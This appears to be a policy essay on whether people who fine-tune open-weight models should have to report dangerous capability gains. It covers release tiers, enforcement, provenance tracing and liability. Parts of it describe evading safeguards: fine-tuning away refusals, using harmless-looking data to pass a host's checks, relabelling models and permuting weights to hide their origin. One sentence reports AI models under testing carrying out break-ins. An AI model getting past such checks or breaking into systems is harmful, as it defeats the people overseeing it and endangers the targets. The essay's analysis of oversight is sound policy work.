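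DeepSeek set out a more detailed policy on December 3, 2026, in a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risk. It covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones separately in each area:

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
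|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Yes, after ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Yes, after further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

The policy's rules on model cards matter more to modifiers. 程 (2026) describes them in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidx. Each card will include at least the model's version, licence, intended uses, known limitations and training data, along with a statement that DeepSeek has assessed the model. That statement will list the risks covered, summarise the test results, including outside ones, and give the reasons for release. DeepSeek also wants the published material to include what downstream companies need for safe deployment.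 The reported list has no item for dangerous modifications.

DeepSeek may have little to report under such an item. The policy requires it to test every open-weight candidate without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is a good test of what people will download, but unlike OpenAI's testing, it doesn't include fine-tuning the model on dangerous material. A model might be rated L1 without its filters but reach L2 after someone else trains it for a weekend.

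The safety margin for L3 models would be especially useful to a modifier, because it indicates how much more capability the model could gain before crossing one of DeepSeek's red lines. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin. The start-up would learn that a margin exists, but not whether its own training was likely to use it up.

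DeepSeek plans to follow news and research about its released models and take feedback through published contact channels, according to 程. This could alert it to new risks, though the reported terms include no promise to warn people who already have the weights. The policy's status is also uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reported on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and that people were reading copies saved by other users.

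The most useful public information for the start-up was DeepLearning.AI's newsletter account of the unintended growth in GLM-5.3's hacking skill. It was almost exactly the warning the start-up needed, but it was about someone else's model.

### What an attacker could learn from a warning

An attacker could use a public warning as instructions, but how much it would help depends on what the attacker would have tried anyway. People in the field already know that fine-tuning can remove refusals, so a developer reveals nothing by repeating it. The hypothetical warning about flaws and repairs would reveal only a little more, because someone who wants an attack tool would train on exploits directly. An honest modifier who never expected the side effect would learn much more from it.

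A warning is more useful to attackers when something stops them from training a model directly on harmful material. A company that hosts fine-tuning might reject a set of exploits but accept a set of repairs. A list of the harmless material that works best, such as the chemistry material that Kaunismaa and colleagues used, would help an attacker get past the host's checks. Warnings carry the same risk when a developer has deliberately weakened a model. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to lower the risk of releasing weights. If either company announced which data restored the ability, and how much of it, attackers would know what to collect.

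Warnings can also help attackers choose between models. If one developer reports that its model scores 38 on a test of dangerous capability after light training, and a rival reports 6, an attacker will download the first model. This may be the hardest harm to avoid, because honest modifiers need the same comparison to choose a safer starting point.

A developer can reduce these problems by publishing the general finding and giving the details to modifiers it has vetted. The Code of Practice accepts a similar division for the safety summaries that signatories publish, from which they may remove material that would undermine their safeguards. For the start-up's base model, the division might look like this:

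| Subject | Public notice | Notice to vetted modifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | Training on security flaws and repairs | Which examples had the most effect |
| Size of the gain | Large enough to need a new assessment | Scores for each amount of training |
| Safeguards | Refusals may not survive fine-tuning | Which added protections lasted longest |
| Retesting | Run a named public exploit test | Access to a harder, secret test |

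The public column would have been enough to make the start-up run a test. It leaves out the exact limit of 30 million tokens, so a modifier might test unnecessarily or have to ask the developer for details. That seems acceptable when the details are dangerous. When they aren't, as with most of the invented warning, the developer should publish them, because a company with a dozen employees is unlikely to be on any developer's list of vetted partners.

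Detailed notices also stop being secret if too many people receive them. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the notice in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 18% for 20 recipients and over 99% for 500. A developer could tell 20 security firms which examples had the most effect and reasonably hope the information would stay secret. Telling every commercial modifier of a popular model would have nearly the same effect as publishing the information a few months later.

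### Reaching people who downloaded the model

The developer of a hosted model can email a warning to every customer, or show it whenever someone starts a fine-tuning job. But Z.ai has no list of the people who downloaded GLM-5.3, and others may have copied the weights from a colleague.

Hugging Face lets a developer ask for a name and email address before a download. The developer could use these addresses to send warnings, but some users would be missed because people can give false details and, under a permissive licence, anyone can repost the weights without the form. The warnings would still reach many honest companies, which are the ones they can influence.

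A public register of warnings could reach people who prefer to stay anonymous. Programmers already use tools that compare the components in their software with lists of known flaws. A similar tool could read the name of the base model from a fine-tuned model's files and look up any warnings about it. The original developer wouldn't need to know who had looked. On Hugging Face, publishers can already record the base model in a standard field, and a merged model could list each of its parents. The start-up's engineers would see the new warning the next time they ran the check, if their records were accurate and their server had internet access.

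No such system amounts to a recall. A food company can ask shops to take a bad batch off the shelves, and most customers don't want to keep it. But the people most interested in a model's dangerous ability are the least likely to delete their copies, and publicity about a withdrawal might prompt others to save one while they can.

Testing before release is therefore more useful for open weights than any later notice. DeepSeek's conditions for L2 models include considering a release in stages. During the first stage, a small group of modifiers could fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and the developer could see which projects produce unexpected skills. If one of those modifiers had trained the model on flaws and repairs, the developer could have put the warning on the download page before the start-up saw the model.

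## Enforcement and the incentive not to report

A reporting duty deters silence only if someone can find out that a modifier kept quiet. In the start-up's case, an enforcer would have to discover a model that sits on a few rented servers and that a dozen people know about. Nobody knows how many private projects like this exist. Even the published models are far too many for a regulator to examine one by one.

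### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026, more than three times the figure Williams and colleagues gave for early 2025. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 2,500 new models a day.

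Some of these are original models, and the clearest figures for modified ones are for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day through July. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The total varies widely by source, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

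A separate tally, Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, sorts 134,553 Qwen derivatives by type. About 70% are adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that work only with the original model. Another 21% are fine-tuned versions and 7% are quantised copies. The tally shows no merged models for any of the 20 organisations it ranks, but merging is a common method, so it probably misses them.

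The number of modifiers is harder to estimate, because one account can publish hundreds of models and private projects aren't counted. As one indication of growth, Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, went from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, though many of them may never have modified a model.

华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 models. If each took one working day to examine, a regulator would need about 200 reviewers for a year, compared with more than 13,000 for the whole site. But downloads are a poor guide to danger, since the start-up's unpublished model has none and a single thief could still put it to use.

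### What each enforcer can see and do

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can do | Would it find the start-up's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Providers' documents and answers | Demand information, impose fines, restrict a model in the EU | No, unless somebody tells it |
| US state attorneys general | Companies' filings, complaints from the public | Sue | No, unless somebody complains |
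| Original developer | Customers' fine-tuning on a hosted model, published versions of an open-weight one | Cut off a customer, sue for breach of licence | Only if the start-up publishes it |
| Model-hosting site | Files, descriptions, accounts, download counts | Remove a model or restrict access | Only if the start-up uploads it |
| Cloud company | The customer's identity, the chips rented, the hours used | Suspend the account | It could see a job running, but not what the model learned |
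| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring | Award damages | Usually only after somebody is hurt |

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes the first confirmed use of these powers. On August 29, Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, confirmed that the Office had sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish the full list. The requests concerned systemic risk and followed break-ins that summer by AI models that were being tested. A company that gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In serious cases,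 the Office can demand corrections or restrict a model's availability in the EU.

These powers are strong over companies that the Office already knows about, but much weaker against modifiers. The Office wrote to about 30 companies, while Qwen alone gains several times that many derivatives every day. 虎嗅网 also points to a gap in timing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A report on the start-up's model would be most useful in that period, when the company has seen the exploits but has not yet sold anything.

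State attorneys general face a similar limit. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. New York and Illinois also wrote their laws for models trained with far more compute than the start-up's. An attorney general could use ordinary consumer protection law if the start-up lied to customers about its product, but a case over its silence about an unexpected skill would be harder to bring.

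The US federal government has shown that it can stop a hosted model quickly. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department on June 12 required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. No order could do this to weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points. For a modified model, that would have to mean before publication.

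Original developers can enforce their licences, but those with open-weight models have little reason to look for breaches. Alibaba advertises the 300,000 derivatives of its models as a sign of success, and a developer that sued modifiers would probably drive them to a rival. For hosted models, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers refuse access to anyone who has broken the rules before. This would require a central register of offenders, because a modifier banned by one developer could otherwise move to another.

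### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A hosting site sees more modified models than anyone else. It could, for example, stop people from finding a dangerous one through a simple search. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported a July count of more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any of these.

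The site's enforcement has been uneven. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had labelled as made for offensive hacking. The same publisher's other unrestricted models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3, and so did other people's models with similar labels. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one. If publishers learn that the site acts on labels, they can describe their models in less revealing terms.

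Hugging Face could test models instead of relying on what publishers write. At $190 for a full test run, testing 2,500 new models a day would cost about $170 million a year. Testing only the models that pass 200 downloads, about one in seven, would reduce that to about $25 million. Up to 200 people would already have a dangerous model before the test, but the site could still stop the thousands of downloads that might follow and send the result to the publisher and the original developer.

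Unlike many hosting sites, a cloud company knows who its customers are. But the start-up's training would not stand out. Its 6 × 10^19 operations would take one H100 chip about 17 hours at full speed, or perhaps 42 hours at typical speeds. On 32 chips, the job would take less than an hour and a half. A cloud company that flagged every job of this size would flag a large share of its ordinary AI customers. To recognise the start-up's job, it would have to read the training data, and many customers rent servers because the owner doesn't do that.

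### Tracing a modified model to its source

If a dangerous model is found with no name attached, an investigator first needs to identify the model it was made from. The label on its download page may name that original model. An adapter's publisher has good reason to name it, because the adapter is useless without it, but publishers of complete models can leave the label blank or fill it in wrongly.

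The investigator can then compare weights. Two models that different companies trained from scratch have unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the weights of an original and its fine-tuned version have a correlation close to 1, compared with close to 0 for unrelated models. A modifier who wants to hide the origin can reorder the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes a simple comparison fail. The investigator can sometimes undo this by matching the units of the two models.

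Investigators can't rely on comparing weights when a model has been distilled, because the new model may differ in size and have entirely different weights. They have to compare outputs instead. Related models tend to make the same unusual mistakes, so their answers to a long list of obscure questions can suggest that they are related. But models can also resemble each other because their developers used the same public texts. Even a small error rate matters when there are many candidates. If a comparison wrongly matches unrelated models only 0.1% of the time, an investigator who compares one suspicious model with 1,000 possible originals has a 63% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.999^1000).

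Both kinds of comparison require access to the model's weights or its direct answers, and an outsider has neither if the start-up sells only lists of flaws. Tracing a model's ancestry also doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, but a regulator can use it to identify which original developer to contact and perhaps which other modified models to test.

### Food records and explosives sales

Tracing would be easier if modifiers had to keep records, as EU food businesses do, but a single missing record can stop the trace. If each modifier has a 90% chance of recording the parent model correctly, an investigator can trace a model through four modifications only about 66% of the time (0.9^4). Food inspectors can visit a factory whose records are incomplete, but AI investigators would have no address for many of the people who modify models.

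The EU's rules on explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that someone could use to make a bomb, put the duty on the seller. Williams and colleagues explain that a company selling ammonium nitrate must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and obtain documents such as a licence. It must also report suspicious transactions and unusually large purchases.

Unlike a duty on modifiers, this approach doesn't require anyone to report themselves, and a seller has much less to lose by reporting a buyer than the buyer would by confessing. It could work for companies that host fine-tuning, which could check customers who want to train on dangerous subjects and report suspicious jobs. It would work badly for open-weight models because there is no sale at which to check anyone. Quantity is also a poor warning sign, because although a bomb-maker may need an unusual amount of fertiliser, the start-up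 needed only a few hours on rented chips.

### Liability after harm

The prospect of paying damages could also make modifiers more careful. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in late 2024 to cover software, including AI, and gave member states until December 2026 to write the changes into national law. Hacker and Holweg explain that the directive treats someone who modifies another company's product as its manufacturer if they change it substantially, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then make it available on the market.

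The start-up will meet the last two conditions once it begins selling. Whether its change is substantial depends on which test a court uses. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's meaning of "substantial" should apply, so that a modifier who becomes a provider also becomes a manufacturer. Under their own test, which includes a scan for serious consequences, the start-up would probably count as a manufacturer. If courts adopted the Commission's one-third compute threshold instead, the start-up would escape product liability along with nearly all of the Act's duties.

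The directive covers death and injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of consumers' data. Suppose a customer uses the start-up's tool to break into a hospital's network and a patient dies. The patient's family might have a claim under the directive, which makes proof easier in cases that involve machine learning. The hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its network. It would have to sue under national law and would normally need to prove that the start-up was at fault. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims like the hospital's, but it withdrew the proposal.

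Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility between the two developers by testing the original model as well as the modified one. If the original doesn't produce the harm in a statistically significant share of attempts, only the modifier is liable. If both the original model and the modification contributed, a victim can claim the full amount from either company. The start-up's hypothetical scores, 40 exploits for the modified model and 2 for the original, would therefore count strongly against it. A victim's lawyer could use the same test results that make the start-up's report useful to a regulator.

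Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store of original models to make such comparisons easier. A developer that didn't deposit a copy would have to show that its model was not to blame, though this would need new legislation. They also want a voluntary register of modified models. Responsible companies would gain some credibility by joining, but a company that suspected its model was dangerous would have little reason to register it.

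### Why it can pay not to test

Suppose the start-up is deciding whether to run a hacking test before its launch, and the law requires modifiers to report only the gains they know about. The test costs $2,000. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case reporting it would cost $200,000 in delayed sales and legal fees. The expected cost of testing is:

cost of the test + chance of a dangerous result × cost of reporting = $2,000 + 0.1 × $200,000 = $22,000

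A duty to report only known gains in dangerous capability can reduce testing, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. Suppose a start-up could test its modified model for $2,000. Without a reporting law, it might run the test out of curiosity or caution. With the law, finding a dangerous capability would also bring the expense of reporting, and the start-up can avoid both expenses by not testing. This problem arises whenever reporting is expensive.

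Original developers have a similar reason to leave reports unread. Hacker and Holweg describe a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act against defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Courts could treat AI developers the same way. Hacker and Holweg also think an original developer may be liable if it failed to warn customers about its model's known limitations. A law could remove the advantage of not knowing by treating developers as aware of a report a few days after it arrives.

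### Making it safer to know

A legislature could require the test itself. The fine for skipping it would have to be large enough to outweigh the expected cost of testing, and the less often the regulator catches violators, the larger the fine must be. The table continues the example.

| Cost of reporting a dangerous result | Expected cost of testing | Smallest effective fine if 2% are caught | Smallest effective fine if 20% are caught |
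|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $22,000 | $1.1 million | $110,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

Lowering the cost of reporting reduces the fine needed to make companies report by more than 80%. This works better for small companies, since a fine of $1.1 million could close the start-up. A regulator can lower the cost by answering reports quickly and letting harmless products go on sale. A duty to test also needs a standard test and a rule that companies keep the results. Otherwise a modifier could comply by using a test too weak to reveal a dangerous capability.

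Protecting companies that report promptly would further reduce the incentive not to report. The law could forbid regulators and courts from treating a report as an admission of fault, and reduce penalties for a company that reports within days. The protection should not cover what the company does after reporting. If the start-up reported its exploits on Monday and sold unrestricted access on Tuesday, a victim should still be able to sue.

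Holding companies liable for what they should have known would make ignorance less attractive. Suppose an untested dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage. The start-up's expected liability is then 0.1 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $10,000. Testing costs more than this when reports are expensive ($22,000), but less when they are cheap ($4,000), so the two remedies work better together. But if the start-up has only $1 million to lose, its expected loss falls to $1,000 and it is again cheaper not to test. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer that might have to pay the full sum would want to see a test. "Should have known" is also a vague standard for a company with no AI safety staff, unless the original developer has given it a specific warning.

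If the start-up's managers decided to say nothing, whistleblower protection could help the engineer who saw the exploits to tell someone. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but the start-up hasn't breached it, so the engineer might not be protected. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers, but not employees of a small modifier. A reporting duty would improve the engineer's position, because the company's silence would then be a breach. Even so, the managers of a twelve-person company could easily guess who had spoken, and if the company never tested the model, employees would have no test result to reveal.

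### Whether to bind modifiers

The main argument for placing legal duties on modifiers is that they have the information. Only the start-up knows that its version writes exploits, and a law that binds other people can't make it report this. Williams and colleagues add that direct duties let a regulator step in without waiting for the original developer. Such duties also make legal requirements clear to well-meaning companies, and light ones such as registration would show regulators who modifies models and why.

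Small companies would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Williams and colleagues warn that some would leave the market and others would not comply. If every modifier had to produce a full safety case, there might not be enough experts to write them or enough officials to read them properly. A narrow duty avoids most of these problems, because a company that has already seen a dangerous result can send a one-page notice without hiring anyone. For testing, Hacker and Holweg suggest risk evaluations before release for substantial changes, and only an internal review and documentation for minor ones.

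A duty to report could also discourage open research. A 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues helped make models' refusals easy to remove by showing that a small part of a model's internal machinery controls them, but it also improved scientists' understanding of how models work. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about models altered in this way. Researchers who deliberately make models dangerous to study them would be among the first to owe reports, and some might choose safer topics to avoid the paperwork. A legislature could exempt techniques that are already well known and accept a draft paper as the report. Exempting researchers from reporting a new and serious gain in dangerous capability would be harder to justify, since their methods work equally well for everyone else.

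A law that binds only original developers would be much easier to enforce, because there are few of them, they have expert staff, and regulators know where to find them. Hacker and Holweg argue on economic grounds that the duty should fall on the party able to prevent harm most cheaply, and one company acting at the source costs less than a thousand acting separately later. Many developers say they already monitor customers, restrict fine-tuning and test how modification could raise risk, so a law could build on existing practice.

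But original developers can't foresee every change, and most of these measures are impractical for open weights. Strict duties could also lead developers to forbid useful modifications or to store customers' conversations for long periods. Williams and colleagues also describe a loophole in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company isn't allowed to use. The law could close this loophole by holding responsible whoever has economic control over the work. None of this would alert anyone to the start-up's result, though a developer that had tested similar training might have prevented it.

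Relying on guidance and liability would cost honest companies least. Governments can publish guidance without passing a law, see which parts work and make those compulsory later. Companies are also less likely to move abroad to avoid it. Liability can cover dangers that no legislator thought to list, and it penalises only harm that happens. However, many small modifiers may never read the guidance, and court rulings develop slowly. Victims often can't see how a model works, which makes carelessness hard to prove. A lawsuit also comes too late to prevent the attack that led to it.

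Williams and colleagues would impose duties on modifiers only after enough harm from modified models had come to light. This is meant to avoid unnecessary burdens, but the wait could be long because such harm is hard to trace. A duty to report known capability gains would produce some evidence before anyone was hurt. It would also be the least burdensome duty to place on modifiers, but it would need to come with a duty to test in the riskiest fields, so that companies did not gain by staying ignorant.

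### Who would never report

Criminals and hostile governments would not report under any of these laws. People who publish under invented names could ignore the duty to report because a regulator would have nobody to fine. Modifiers in countries without such a law would have no such duty. Honest modifiers would also fail to report if their tests missed the danger or the law didn't require them to test.

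Reports from the remaining modifiers would still be useful, because people often discover the same things independently. Suppose that over a year 16 honest modifiers and four malicious ones each find, at random times, that a certain kind of training turns a popular open-weight model into an attack tool. If half of the honest ones report it, there are eight reporters and four attackers, so the chance that a report comes before any attacker's discovery is 8/12, or 67%. On average, the first report would arrive after about 1.3 months and the first attacker would succeed after 2.4, giving defenders about five weeks to start repairing the software most at risk.

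Real attackers would probably do better than this, since they look for such tools deliberately, while the start-up found one by accident. If eight attackers were searching instead of four, the chance of an earlier report would fall to 50%. Defenders would still learn from a late report which models attackers might be using and what those models can do. Without it, they might learn this only from the attack on the hospital.
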